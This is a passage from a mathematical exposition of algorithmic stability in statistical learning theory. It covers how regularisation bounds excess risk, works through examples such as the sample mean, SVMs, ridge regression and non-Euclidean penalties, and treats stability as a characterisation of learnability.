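$$\mathbb{E}\,F(A(S)) - F(w^\star) \;\le\; \gamma + \mathbb{E}\,\Big[F_S(A(S)) - \min_{w \in W} F_S(w)\Big].$$

The minimum of $F_S$ can replace $F_S(w^\star)$ here because $F_S(w^\star)$ is never lower. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the stability rate plus the optimisation error, measured here from that minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the result in this form. Exact ERM has zero optimisation error, so an empirical minimiser with uniform stability $\gamma$ has expected excess risk at most $\gamma$.

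### The mean of bounded data

Take $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 and estimate their mean under the squared loss $f(w; z) = (w - z)^2$. ERM returns the sample mean $\hat w$. Replacing one number moves the mean by at most $1/n$, to $\hat w'$ say, and the loss at any test point $z$ in $[0,1]$ changes by

$$|(\hat w - z)^2 - (\hat w' - z)^2| = |\hat w - \hat w'|\,|\hat w + \hat w' - 2z| \le \frac{2}{n}.$$

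So the expected gap is at most $2/n$. In this case we can also work out the gap exactly. If the data have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,F(\hat w) = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,F_S(\hat w) = \sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The sample mean has mean squared error $\sigma^2/n$, so its population risk is higher than that of $\mu$ by $\sigma^2/n$ on average. Its risk on its own sample is lower than that of $\mu$ by the same average amount, so the expected gap is $2\sigma^2/n$. Data in $[0,1]$ have variance at most 1/4, so the gap is at most $1/(2n)$, a quarter of the bound from uniform stability.

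For $n = 100$ the bound is 0.02. Fair coin tosses, coded as 0 and 1, have a gap of 0.005, and data that always equal 0.7 have no gap. The bound is the same in both cases because it depends only on the worst sample, which is a hundred zeros. Changing one of them to a 1 lowers the loss at $z = 1$ from 1 to $0.99^2$, a change of 0.0199. This change is unlikely, because a distribution that typically produces a hundred zeros almost never produces a 1.

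The same example shows the trade-off between stability and fit. Suppose the statistician reports the midpoint between the sample mean and 1/2. Replacing one example now changes the loss by at most $0.75/n$, so $\gamma$ falls from 0.02 to 0.0075. But if the true mean is 0.9, the optimisation error is about 0.04, and more data will not reduce it.

A rule that simply minimises empirical error can be stable. The sample mean is such a rule, and the curvature of the squared loss keeps it stable. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore overgeneralised when they wrote that their method does not suit these rules because they are not stable.

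All of this concerns the average over samples, and positive and negative gaps can cancel in an average. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore bounded the mean square of the gap as well. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, it is at most

$$\frac{M^2}{2n} + 3M\,\mathbb{E}\,|f(A(S); z_i) - f(A(S^{(i)}); z_i)| \;\le\; \frac{M^2}{2n} + 3M\gamma.$$

With a hundred coin tosses and $\gamma = 0.02$, this bound allows a root-mean-square gap of 0.25, while the true gap is about 0.009. They also proved a bound that holds with high probability.

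### Worst case or average?

The proof of the replace-one identity does not require the full strength of uniform stability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish three notions of stability based on replacing an example, and the table compares them with Bousquet and Elisseeff's version, which is based on removing one. Each notion requires a change in loss to be small.

| Notion | Which example changes | Sample | Where we measure the loss |
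|---|---|---|---|
| Strong uniform replace-one | worst position | worst | worst test point |
| Uniform replace-one | average over positions | worst | worst test point |
| Average replace-one | average over positions | average under $D$ | at the new example, with signs kept |
| Uniform removal | worst position, with no replacement | worst | worst test point |

Strong uniform replace-one stability is uniform stability as defined above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the longer name for rules that may be randomised, and average the loss over that randomness. Strong uniform replace-one stability implies uniform replace-one stability, because an average over positions cannot exceed the maximum. Uniform replace-one stability in turn implies average replace-one stability, which by the identity is the expected gap, up to sign, so any of the three bounds the expected gap.

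The reverse implications do not hold. For example, suppose a rule receives 10,000 examples but trains on only the first 100. Replacing any of the other 9,900 changes nothing, so the average change over positions is at most $0.01M$, even though replacing one of the first 100 might change the loss by as much as $M$. The rule is then stable in the uniform replace-one sense but not in the strong one.

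Removal and replacement stability also differ. If removing any one example changes the loss by at most $\beta$, then replacing one changes it by at most $2\beta$, so $\gamma \le 2\beta$. This is because $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ share the other $n-1$ examples, and each is one removal away from them. Replacement stability does not imply removal stability. For example, a rule that returns one fixed vector when $n$ is even and a different one when $n$ is odd is perfectly stable under replacement, but removing an example can change its loss a great deal. For the weaker notions of stability, removal stability can also fail to imply replacement stability, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the two as incomparable in general.

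An easy learning problem can have a good rule that is stable on average but no good rule that is uniformly stable. In the appendix to their 2010 article, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example due to Samuel Kutin and Partha Niyogi. The data are zeros and ones, the learner must guess a single bit $h$, and the loss is $|h - z|$. Majority vote is a good rule. With 101 fair coin tosses, replacing one toss changes the vote only if the other hundred split evenly and the new toss differs from the old one. This has probability about 0.04, and the probability shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample grows, so majority vote is stable on average. But changing the guess changes the loss by 1 at every test point. A rule with uniform stability below 1 therefore can't change its guess when a single toss changes, so it must give the same guess for every sample. If the data always take the other value,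 its excess risk is 1.

Bousquet and Elisseeff ran into the same obstacle with classifiers, because a loss that counts mistakes jumps between 0 and 1. They let the classifier output a real-valued score and gave partial loss to scores that have the right sign but lie within $\rho$ of zero. This loss has slope $1/\rho$, so if removing an example changes any score by at most $\beta$, the loss changes by at most $\beta/\rho$. Feldman and Vondrak mention another solution, which is to randomise the prediction and measure the expected number of mistakes. For example, if a coin toss is predicted to be one with probability equal to the share of ones in the sample, changing one toss in the sample changes that probability only slightly.

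### From nearest neighbours to support vector machines

The earliest bounds of this kind were for classifiers that use only nearby cases. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied $k$-local rules, which label a new patient from the $k$ most similar patients in the sample. They estimated the error rate by deleting each training patient in turn, classifying that patient from the rest, and counting the mistakes. They showed that the mean square difference between this leave-one-out estimate and the true error rate is at most a constant divided by $n$, where the constant depends only on $k$ and the number of classes.

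Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, give a compact version in which the role of stability is easy to see. Writing $F_{\text{loo}}$ for the leave-one-out estimate,

$$\mathbb{E}\,(F - F_{\text{loo}})^2 \;\le\; \frac1n + 6\,P(\text{deleting one example changes the decision}) \;\le\; \frac{1 + 6k}{n}.$$

Deleting a patient can change the prediction only if that patient was among the $k$ nearest to the new one, which by symmetry has probability $k/n$. With $k = 5$ and ten thousand patients, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is at most 5.6 percentage points. For a majority vote between two classes, Devroye and Wagner improved the dependence on $k$ to $\sqrt k$, because removing one vote usually doesn't change the majority.

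Uniform convergence gives no useful bound for nearest-neighbour rules, because they can label any finite set of distinct points in any way and so have infinite VC dimension. Rogers and Wagner's bound still applies because it depends on what the rule does with a sample, not on how many classifiers it could have produced from other samples.

This bound applies to the leave-one-out estimate, and the training error behaves differently. With $k = 1$ and no two patients alike, every training patient is their own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero even if the labels are coin tosses and the true error rate is one half. Deleting a patient rarely affects the decision for a new one, but it often affects the decision for the deleted patient. Bousquet and Elisseeff define hypothesis stability as the expected change in loss at a fresh example, and this controls the leave-one-out error. They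 define pointwise hypothesis stability as the expected change at the deleted example, and this controls the training error. Uniform stability covers both, but it excludes the one-nearest-neighbour rule because a single deletion can reverse a prediction.

The stronger condition was worth having because Bousquet and Elisseeff could verify it for methods in wide use. They considered predictors $g$ that are linear after a kernel has mapped the inputs into a new space, possibly of infinite dimension. If the mapped inputs have length at most $\kappa$, the loss changes by at most $s$ per unit change in the prediction, and the loss is convex in the prediction, then minimising the average loss plus $\lambda\|g\|^2$ has removal stability

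$$\beta \le \frac{s^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}.$$

The slope $s$ enters twice, because a steeper loss lets one example move the minimiser further and also makes the loss change more for a given movement. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss $\max\{0, 1 - y\,g(x)\}$, which has slope at most 1. Ridge regression uses the squared loss, and for labels between 0 and $Y$ Bousquet and Elisseeff take $s = 2Y$. The last column below doubles $\beta$ to allow for replacement and rewrites the penalty as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|^2$.

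| Method | Removal stability $\beta$, penalty $\lambda\lVert g\rVert^2$ | Replacement stability $\gamma$, penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | $\kappa^2/(2\lambda n)$ | $2\kappa^2/(\lambda n)$ |
| Ridge regression | $2\kappa^2Y^2/(\lambda n)$ | $8\kappa^2Y^2/(\lambda n)$ |

Logistic loss also has slope at most 1 in the score, so the first row applies to the hospital example with $\kappa = 1$. For ten thousand patients and a penalty of $0.01\|w\|^2$, the expected gap is at most 0.01, which is small compared with the loss of 0.693 at $w = 0$. The bound does not depend on how many measurements the hospital takes from each patient. With a Gaussian kernel, the predictors belong to an infinite-dimensional space, but $\kappa$ is still 1 and the calculation is the same. Neither case requires describing the set of possible predictors or measuring its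 complexity.

The penalty makes this possible, but with a penalty of $0.00001\|w\|^2$ the bound on the gap rises to 10, which is useless. Each new algorithm also needs its own analysis, whereas a uniform convergence bound covers any rule that chooses from the same set. Bousquet and Elisseeff left out the unpenalised intercept that support vector machines normally include, and did not know whether their argument could handle it.

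The ridge constant assumes that the squared loss has slope at most $2Y$. This holds only while predictions stay between 0 and $Y$, as the labels do, and the method doesn't guarantee this. Comparing the minimiser with $g = 0$ shows only that predictions are at most $\kappa Y/\sqrt\lambda$ in magnitude. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ in the original penalty, this bound is $10Y$, so the slope could be as large as $22Y$, and the general formula would then give a constant 121 times as large.

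In all these methods the loss depends on the parameters through a single prediction, a case uniform convergence could already handle. The missing-data loss does not have this form, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues needed a bound of the same order, $1/(\lambda n)$, for every convex Lipschitz loss.

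## How does regularisation guarantee that insensitivity?

If a function rises steeply on every side of its lowest point, a small change to the function can move that point only a little. The penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ makes the regularised objective rise in this way, and replacing one of the $n$ examples changes the empirical risk only slightly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive a bound from this for every convex Lipschitz loss.

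### How far one example can move the minimiser

Let $g(w; z)$ be a loss that is $\lambda$-strongly convex and $L$-Lipschitz in $w$ over a convex set $W$, and let $G_S$ be its average over the sample $S$. Let $S'$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$. Let $\hat w$ and $\hat w'$ be the minimisers of $G_S$ and $G_{S'}$, and let $r$ be the distance between them.

Since $\hat w'$ lies at distance $r$ from the minimiser of $G_S$, strong convexity gives

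$$G_S(\hat w') - G_S(\hat w) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{2}r^2.$$

The same difference also has an upper limit. The two averages share $n-1$ of their terms, so we can write it as

$$\big[G_{S'}(\hat w') - G_{S'}(\hat w)\big] + \frac{g(\hat w'; z_i) - g(\hat w; z_i)}{n} + \frac{g(\hat w; z_i') - g(\hat w'; z_i')}{n}.$$

The square bracket is at most zero, because $\hat w'$ minimises $G_{S'}$. By the Lipschitz condition, each fraction is at most $Lr/n$. Therefore

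$$\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2 \le \frac{2Lr}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \le \frac{4L}{\lambda n}.$$

The lower limit grows with the square of $r$ and the upper limit only with $r$, so $r$ cannot be large. The Lipschitz condition also limits the change in loss at any test point to at most $Lr$, which gives $\gamma \le 4L^2/(\lambda n)$. An empirical minimiser with uniform stability $\gamma$ has expected excess risk at most $\gamma$, so the expected excess risk is also at most $4L^2/(\lambda n)$. Theorem 2 of the 2010 article states that, for a single sample, the excess risk is at most $4L^2/(\delta\lambda n)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

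The proof uses the strong convexity of $G_S$ but not of $G_{S'}$. Since $G_{S'}$ is also strongly convex, the term in square brackets is at most $-\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2$. Moving this to the left-hand side gives $\lambda r^2 \le 2Lr/n$, which halves the bound on the distance.

For regularised ERM, $g$ is a convex loss $f$ plus the penalty. The penalty then contributes $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\|\hat w'\|^2 - \|\hat w\|^2)$ to the first fraction's numerator and the negative of this to the second's, so it cancels. Only the steepness of $f$ remains, and

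$$\|\hat w_\lambda - \hat w_\lambda'\| \le \frac{2L}{\lambda n}, \qquad \gamma \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead apply their theorem to the whole penalised loss, whose Lipschitz constant is up to $L + \lambda B$. Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 argument already used the optimality of both minimisers and leads to the sharper constant, though they stated it for losses that depend on a single prediction. The distance bound is also the sensitivity that determines how much noise private learning adds.

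A mechanical analogy gives the same formula. The penalty acts like a spring of stiffness $\lambda$ that ties $w$ to the origin, and each example exerts a force of at most $L/n$ on $w$. Replacing an example removes one force and adds another, so the total force changes by at most $2L/n$ and $w$ moves by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$.

No better constant is possible in general. Let $w$ be a real number, let each $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $f(w; z) = Lzw$. The regularised minimiser is $-L\bar z/\lambda$, where $\bar z$ is the sample mean. Changing one $z$ from $+1$ to $-1$ moves the minimiser by exactly $2L/(\lambda n)$. If the signs are fair coin tosses, the expected generalisation gap is $L^2/(\lambda n)$, half the stability bound.

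Some losses, such as the squared loss in the sample mean example, are curved enough without a penalty. With this fixed curvature, plain ERM has expected excess risk of order $1/n$, which shrinks much faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ typical when a penalty has to supply the curvature.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The penalty also has a cost, since it can raise the empirical risk of $\hat w_\lambda$ above that of $w^\star$ by up to $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w^\star\|^2$. Adding the stability bound gives

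$$\mathbb{E}\,F(\hat w_\lambda) - F(w^\star) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda B^2}{2} + \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

The first term rises with $\lambda$ and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

$$\lambda = \frac{2L}{B\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{where the bound is}\qquad \frac{2LB}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $L = B = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the best weight is $\lambda = 0.02$ and the bound is also 0.02.

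| $\lambda$ | Bias, $\lambda B^2/2$ | Instability, $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ | Bound on expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0001 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

At $\lambda = 0.2$ the solution barely depends on any one example, but the penalty keeps it near the origin even when a longer vector would fit the data better, and collecting more data at the same $\lambda$ does not remove this bias. At $\lambda = 0.0002$ there is almost no bias, but the guarantee is useless because one example could move the minimiser a long way. Small errors in $\lambda$ have little effect on the bound. Hardt and Recht suggest $L/(B\sqrt n)$, which is half the best value but raises the bound by only a quarter.

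These figures apply to the hospital's logistic regression with weight vectors of length at most 1, however many measurements it takes, and to the missing-data problem in infinitely many dimensions, where plain ERM fails. $\lambda$ depends only on $L$, $B$ and $n$, so the same rate holds for every distribution, as learnability requires. To bring the expected excess risk below $\tau$, the learner needs $4L^2B^2/\tau^2$ examples.

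Nothing in the derivation requires the comparison vector to be $w^\star$. For any fixed $u$ in $W$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,F(\hat w_\lambda) \;\le\; F(u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2 + \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

A short vector with a low population risk therefore gives a better guarantee than the radius $B$ does. Hardt and Recht use this kind of comparison for support vector machines. Suppose every input has length at most 1 and some unit vector $v$ separates the two classes with margin $\rho$, meaning that $y\langle v, x\rangle \ge \rho$ for every patient. The vector $v/\rho$ then has zero hinge loss and length $1/\rho$. With $\lambda = 2\rho/\sqrt n$, the expected hinge loss is at most $2/(\rho\sqrt n)$. The expected error rate has the same limit, because the hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss. For a margin of 0.1, the limit is 20 per cent with ten thousand examples and 2 per cent with a million.

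### From the average sample to the one in hand

An expected excess risk of 0.02 is an average over samples, and the hospital has only one sample. Theorem 3 of the 2010 article covers a single sample. With $\lambda = 4L/(B\sqrt{\delta n})$,

$$F(\hat w_\lambda) - F(w^\star) \;\le\; \frac{4LB}{\sqrt{\delta n}}\left(1 + \frac{8}{\delta n}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $L = B = 1$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.18, nine times the bound on the average.

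A factor of two comes from the looser distance bound and from counting the penalty in the Lipschitz constant. Repeating the proof with the distance $2L/(\lambda n)$ gives $2LB/\sqrt{\delta n}$, or about 0.089. The other factor, $1/\sqrt{0.05} \approx 4.5$, comes from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ exceeds $m/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$.

Markov's inequality gives a loose bound because it uses only the mean. It must hold even for a quantity with mean $m$ that is zero in 95 per cent of samples and $20m$ in the rest. Applied directly to the bound of 0.02, it would give 0.4. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues get a tighter bound by applying it to the excess of the penalised population risk. The bias term $\lambda B^2/2$ is the same for every sample, so only the instability term is multiplied by $1/\delta$. Increasing $\lambda$ to balance the two terms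 again leaves a factor of $1/\sqrt\delta$ in the final bound. Reducing the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.0005 therefore still multiplies the leading term by ten. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suspected that the true dependence on $\delta$ was only logarithmic.

### What each assumption does

The Lipschitz condition limits how much a single example can change the estimate. Suppose the hospital estimates a typical cost per stay, in thousands of pounds, by minimising a regularised average loss with $\lambda = 0.02$ over ten thousand patients. Under the absolute loss $|w - z|$, which is 1-Lipschitz, replacing one patient moves the estimate by at most 0.01, or £10, however expensive the new patient is. Under the squared loss, the estimate is about 0.99 times the sample mean, so a new patient who costs £1 million more than the old one moves it by £99. Unless costs are capped, this change can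 be arbitrarily large.

Smoothness, a limit $\beta$ on how fast the gradient changes, can replace the Lipschitz condition. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in *Regularization and Stability* that bounded convex problems with smooth losses are learnable too. A non-negative smooth loss satisfies $\|\nabla f\|^2 \le 2\beta f$, so it can be steep only where it is large. Some limit on the loss itself is still necessary. In the cost example, the squared loss is smooth, but its value at $w = 0$ can be as large as the costs allow.

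Without convexity, a small penalty may not remove competing minima. Take $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, let each $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let

$$f(w; z) = -\frac{w^2}{2} + \frac{zw}{2}.$$

For any $\lambda$ below 1, the penalised empirical risk is lowest at one end of the interval, determined by the majority sign. If one example decides the majority, changing it moves the minimiser from $-1$ to $1$, a distance of 2 at every sample size. A $\lambda$ above 1 restores stability, but then the minimiser stays near 0 when the signs are fair coin tosses, and its excess risk approaches 1/2. The proof requires only the two penalised averages to be convex, so a few losses can be non-convex if the others compensate.

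The theorem does not justify using the squared-norm penalty, which practitioners call weight decay, on neural networks, because their usual training objective is not convex. The penalty can also have little effect on test accuracy. Hardt and Recht report an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on randomly cropped images, that reached 89.05 per cent test accuracy with the penalty and 89.31 per cent without it.

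The distance bound holds for any two samples that differ in one example, without assuming boundedness or independence. We use boundedness to limit the bias term $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w^\star\|^2$. If the best vector $w^\star$ could be arbitrarily long, this term could be arbitrarily large, and no single rate would cover all distributions. We use the independence of the examples only to pass from stability to the expected gap.

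The stability theorem also requires both samples to use the same $\lambda$. If the hospital chooses the penalty weight by cross-validation, replacing a patient might change the choice. Attia and Koren (2022), in *Uniform Stability for First-Order Empirical Risk Minimization*, bound the distance between the minimisers of one objective under two penalty weights. For weights of 0.02 and 0.04 and vectors of length at most 1, their bound allows a distance of up to 0.58 at any sample size. By comparison, a replacement at fixed $\lambda = 0.02$ moves the minimiser by at most 0.01 when $n = 10{,}000$. Without further argument, the theorem therefore does not cover a procedure that also chooses $\lambda$ from the data.

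### Complexity or stability?

Textbooks often explain the penalty as a limit on complexity. In this account, it confines the solution to short vectors, and uniform convergence over that smaller set bounds the generalisation gap. Even while proving stability, Bousquet and Elisseeff described regularisation in similar terms, as accepting more training errors in exchange for a simpler function.

The proof relies little on this, as the hospital example shows. Comparing $\hat w_\lambda$ with $w = 0$, whose logistic loss is 0.693, gives a limit of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.693/\lambda}$ on the length of $\hat w_\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.02$ this limit is 8.3, but $W$ already restricts the length to at most 1, so the comparison excludes nothing. The limit loosens further as $n$ grows and $\lambda$ shrinks. Stability comes from the curvature of the penalty, which is the same at every point of $W$. Hardt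 and Recht point out that the resulting bound does not explicitly depend on the complexity of the model class.

For logistic regression, both explanations lead to the same bound. The standard Rademacher argument bounds the expected excess risk of plain ERM over the ball by $2LB/\sqrt n$, which is again 0.02. Linear predictors alone therefore give no reason to prefer either explanation. In the missing-data problem, however, uniform convergence fails even over a very small ball, while the penalty still works, so only the second explanation can account for the result.

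Feldman's counterexamples also distinguish the effect of favouring simple vectors from that of adding curvature. They still hold under a penalty on the sum of absolute values, which favours simple vectors but is piecewise linear and so adds no curvature. A squared-norm penalty with a suitable weight, which does add curvature, would rule them out.

Stability was also the earlier purpose of regularisation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace this use to inverse problems, in which a scientist tries to recover a cause from its measured effects and a tiny measurement error can change the answer completely. Jacques Hadamard recognised in 1902 that such a problem is well posed only if its solution is stable, and work by Andrey Tikhonov in 1943 and David Phillips in 1962 made regularisation widely known as a way to stabilise the solution.

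The same mechanism explains why Zinkevich's online method can learn problems on which ERM fails. His algorithm has no visible penalty, but Shalev-Shwartz had shown in his doctoral thesis that it approximately solves the dual of the regularised problem, an equivalent problem with one variable per example. The 2009 paper therefore attributes the online method's success and ERM's failure to regularisation rather than to whether the examples are processed one at a time or all at once.

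### Stopping before the exact minimum

In practice an optimiser returns a vector whose penalised empirical risk is slightly above the minimum, by $\epsilon$ say. Strong convexity limits how far this vector can be from $\hat w_\lambda$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - \hat w_\lambda\|^2 \le \epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|w - \hat w_\lambda\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda}}.$$

If the optimiser gets within $\epsilon$ of the minimum objective value, its outputs on two samples that differ in one example are at most $2L/(\lambda n) + 2\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$ apart. Because of the square root, $\epsilon$ must be very small to keep the second term small. With $L = 1$, $\lambda = 0.02$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the exact minimisers are at most 0.01 apart. To guarantee that the outputs are within 0.02 of each other, the optimiser must get within $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ of the minimum.

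For a smooth loss, reaching this precision takes little computation. The logistic loss with inputs of length at most 1 has second derivatives of at most 1/4, so the penalised objective's curvature lies between 0.02 and 0.27 in every direction. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the remaining error by at most $1 - 0.02/0.27$. Starting from $w = 0$, about 200 steps are enough.

Attia and Koren build a general conversion on this fact. Take any method for minimising smooth convex functions and run it on the empirical risk with a large penalty, restarting it from its own output until it is very close to the penalised minimum. Then halve $\lambda$ and repeat. When a stage with weight $\lambda$ ends, the output has uniform stability at most $6L^2/(\lambda n)$. Four of the six units come from their bound for the exact minimisers, and each of the two approximations adds one. (With the sharper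 distance bound the total would be four.)

If the original method has an error of order $1/T^a$ after $T$ steps, the converted method has the same rate up to logarithmic factors, and stability of order $T^a/n$. Converting the accelerated gradient method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983 gives an error of about $1/T^2$ and stability of order $T^2/n$. This settled the open problem of whether a method with the optimal convergence rate could also have the matching stability on every smooth problem. Without the conversion, the sensitivity of Nesterov's method to one example can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

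### Measuring distance in other ways

Both $L$ and $B$ depend on how we measure distance, and Euclidean length can be a poor choice. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 measurements per patient, each between $-1$ and $1$, and uses only weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. An input can have Euclidean length up to $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$, so $L = 31.6$. With ten thousand patients and $B = 1$, the bound is 0.63, hardly better than the loss of 0.693 at $w = 0$. If we instead measure distance between weight vectors by the sum of absolute differences, the loss is 1-Lipschitz.

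The stability proof works for any norm, provided that the penalty is strongly convex in the same norm. For the sum of absolute values, a suitable penalty on this set is the negative entropy $\sum_j w_j \log w_j$, which Attia and Koren use as one of their examples. Its values span a range of $\log d$. Weighting it by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,F(\hat w_\lambda) - F(w^\star) \;\le\; \lambda\log d + \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n},$$

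and the best $\lambda$ makes the right-hand side $2L\sqrt{2\log d/n}$. In the hospital's case this is 0.074, against 0.63 for the Euclidean bound.

The same approach works for the norms $\|w\|_p = \left(\sum_j |w_j|^p\right)^{1/p}$ with $p$ between 1 and 2, for which Attia and Koren use the penalty $\|w\|_p^2/(2(p-1))$. For $p$ above 2 it fails in high dimensions, whatever strongly convex penalty is used. If we start at the origin and move each coordinate in turn by $d^{-1/p}$, we can always choose the direction, up or down, so that a penalty that is $\mu$-strongly convex in the $p$-norm rises by at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d^{-2/p}$. After $d$ steps the vector has $p$-norm 1, and the penalty has risen by at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d^{\,1-2/p}$. To keep the penalty's range on the unit ball below a constant, $\mu$ must shrink like $d^{-(1-2/p)}$. With $p = 4$ and $d = 10{,}000$, that is a factor of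 100.

Vary, Martínez-Rubio and Rebeschini (2024), in *Black-Box Uniform Stability for Non-Euclidean Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the square with a higher power. The function $\frac{2^{p-2}}{p}\|w\|_p^p$ is uniformly convex: adding $\lambda$ times this function to a convex objective makes the total rise by at least $\lambda r^p/p$ at distance $r$ from its minimiser, in any dimension. Using the curvature of both objectives as before,

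$$\frac{2\lambda}{p}r^p \le \frac{2Lr}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \le \left(\frac{pL}{\lambda n}\right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

At $p = 2$ this is the usual $2L/(\lambda n)$. For larger $p$ the distance shrinks more slowly with $n$, because a higher power is flatter near its minimum and so penalises small movements less.

Vary and colleagues prove a bound of this form for near-minimisers, with larger constants, and choose $\lambda$ to balance it against the bias. The expected excess risk is then at most $16LB/n^{1/p}$, where $L$ and $B$ now refer to the $p$-norm. With $p = 4$ and ten thousand examples, $n^{-1/p}$ is 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the Euclidean case. The slower rate comes from the problem rather than the penalty, since when $d > 48n$ no learner confined to the ball can guarantee an expected excess risk below $LB/(16n^{1/p})$ for every distribution. In their construction, each example gives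 evidence about the sign of only one coordinate of a hidden vector, and there are too few examples to cover all the coordinates.

If there are fewer dimensions than examples, the Euclidean penalty is the better choice even for a $p$-norm problem. Its excess risk is of order $LB\,d^{1/2-1/p}/\sqrt n$. With $p = 4$, $d = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is about $0.03LB$ before constants, compared with $0.1LB$ for the fourth-power penalty. If there are more dimensions than examples, the $p$-norm penalty can be better, particularly when the best predictor spreads its weight evenly over many coordinates and so has a large Euclidean length. Vary and colleagues calculate that the bound can then be lower by a factor of up to $(d/n)^{1/2-1/p}$, which is about 3.2 when $p = 4$ and $d = 100n$.

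Attia and Koren had left open whether an arbitrary optimiser can also be converted into a stable one when distance is not Euclidean, and Vary and colleagues show that it can. The obstacle was the restarting step. In the Euclidean case, each run reduces the distance to the minimiser by a fixed factor, which speeds up the next run because its speed depends on the squared remaining distance. In other norms, the speed of standard methods generally depends on a different measure of distance, which need not shrink at the same rate. Vary and colleagues restart the optimiser on an objective with the $p$-th power penalty and show that uniform convexity restores enough progress per run. Their conversion requires an optimiser whose steps stay within a known distance of the starting point. For $p$ below 2, the penalty is less smooth than usual, so the optimiser must also handle less smooth objectives.

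## Is stability necessary for learning?

Regularised ERM learns every bounded, convex, Lipschitz problem because it is stable, but there might be other problems that only unstable rules can learn. Sayan Mukherjee, Partha Niyogi, Tomaso Poggio and Ryan Rifkin argued in 2006 that the stability of ERM is necessary and sufficient for learning. They assumed that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds, so, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, their result characterised learnability only in settings where uniform convergence already did. It does not cover the missing-data problem, which is learnable although ERM is unstable on it.

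### A stable rule for every learnable problem

The 2010 article drops this assumption and allows rules other than ERM. Let $F^\star$ be the smallest population risk that any hypothesis in a problem achieves, and let $A$ be a learning rule. Three properties matter, each with a rate that goes to zero as $n$ grows:

| Property of $A$ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Consistent | $\mathbb{E}\,[F(A(S)) - F^\star] \le \varepsilon_{\text{cons}}(n)$ |
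| Asymptotic empirical risk minimiser (AERM) | $\mathbb{E}\,[F_S(A(S)) - \min F_S] \le \varepsilon_{\text{erm}}(n)$ |
| Generalising | $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert F(A(S)) - F_S(A(S))\rvert \le \varepsilon_{\text{gen}}(n)$ |

A property is universal if one rate covers every distribution, so a problem is learnable when it has a universally consistent rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable if and only if some rule is both a universal AERM and uniformly replace-one stable. (This is the notion that averages the change in loss over the positions in the sample.)

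One direction follows from the replace-one identity, which gives $\varepsilon_{\text{cons}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{stable}} + \varepsilon_{\text{erm}}$. For the other, suppose that losses lie between $-M$ and $M$ and that some rule learns the problem at rate $\varepsilon_{\text{cons}}$. Then there is a rule, possibly a different one, with

$$\varepsilon_{\text{stable}}(n) = \frac{2M}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{erm}}(n) = 3\,\varepsilon_{\text{cons}}(n^{1/4}) + \frac{8M}{\sqrt n}.$$

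Because of the fourth root, this conversion needs a very large number of examples. Suppose $\varepsilon_{\text{cons}}(n) = 2/\sqrt n$, the rate of regularised ERM when $L = B = 1$. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon_{\text{cons}}(n^{1/4}) = \varepsilon_{\text{cons}}(10)$ is 0.63, so the guarantee on excess empirical risk is about 1.9, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 170 trillion examples. Regularised ERM with $\lambda = 0.02$ does far better at $n = 10{,}000$, since its empirical risk is within 0.01 of the minimum on every sample and its uniform stability is also 0.01. The theorem is about what exists in principle, and its rates don't indicate what a good algorithm can achieve.

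### Stability from discarded data

The proof of the hard direction starts with any universally consistent rule $A$, however unstable. A new rule $A'$ applies $A$ to the first $\sqrt n$ examples and ignores the rest. Replacing an example that $A'$ uses changes the loss by at most $2M$, and replacing any other example has no effect. The average change over all $n$ positions is therefore at most $2M/\sqrt n$, as with the earlier rule that trained on 100 examples out of 10,000.

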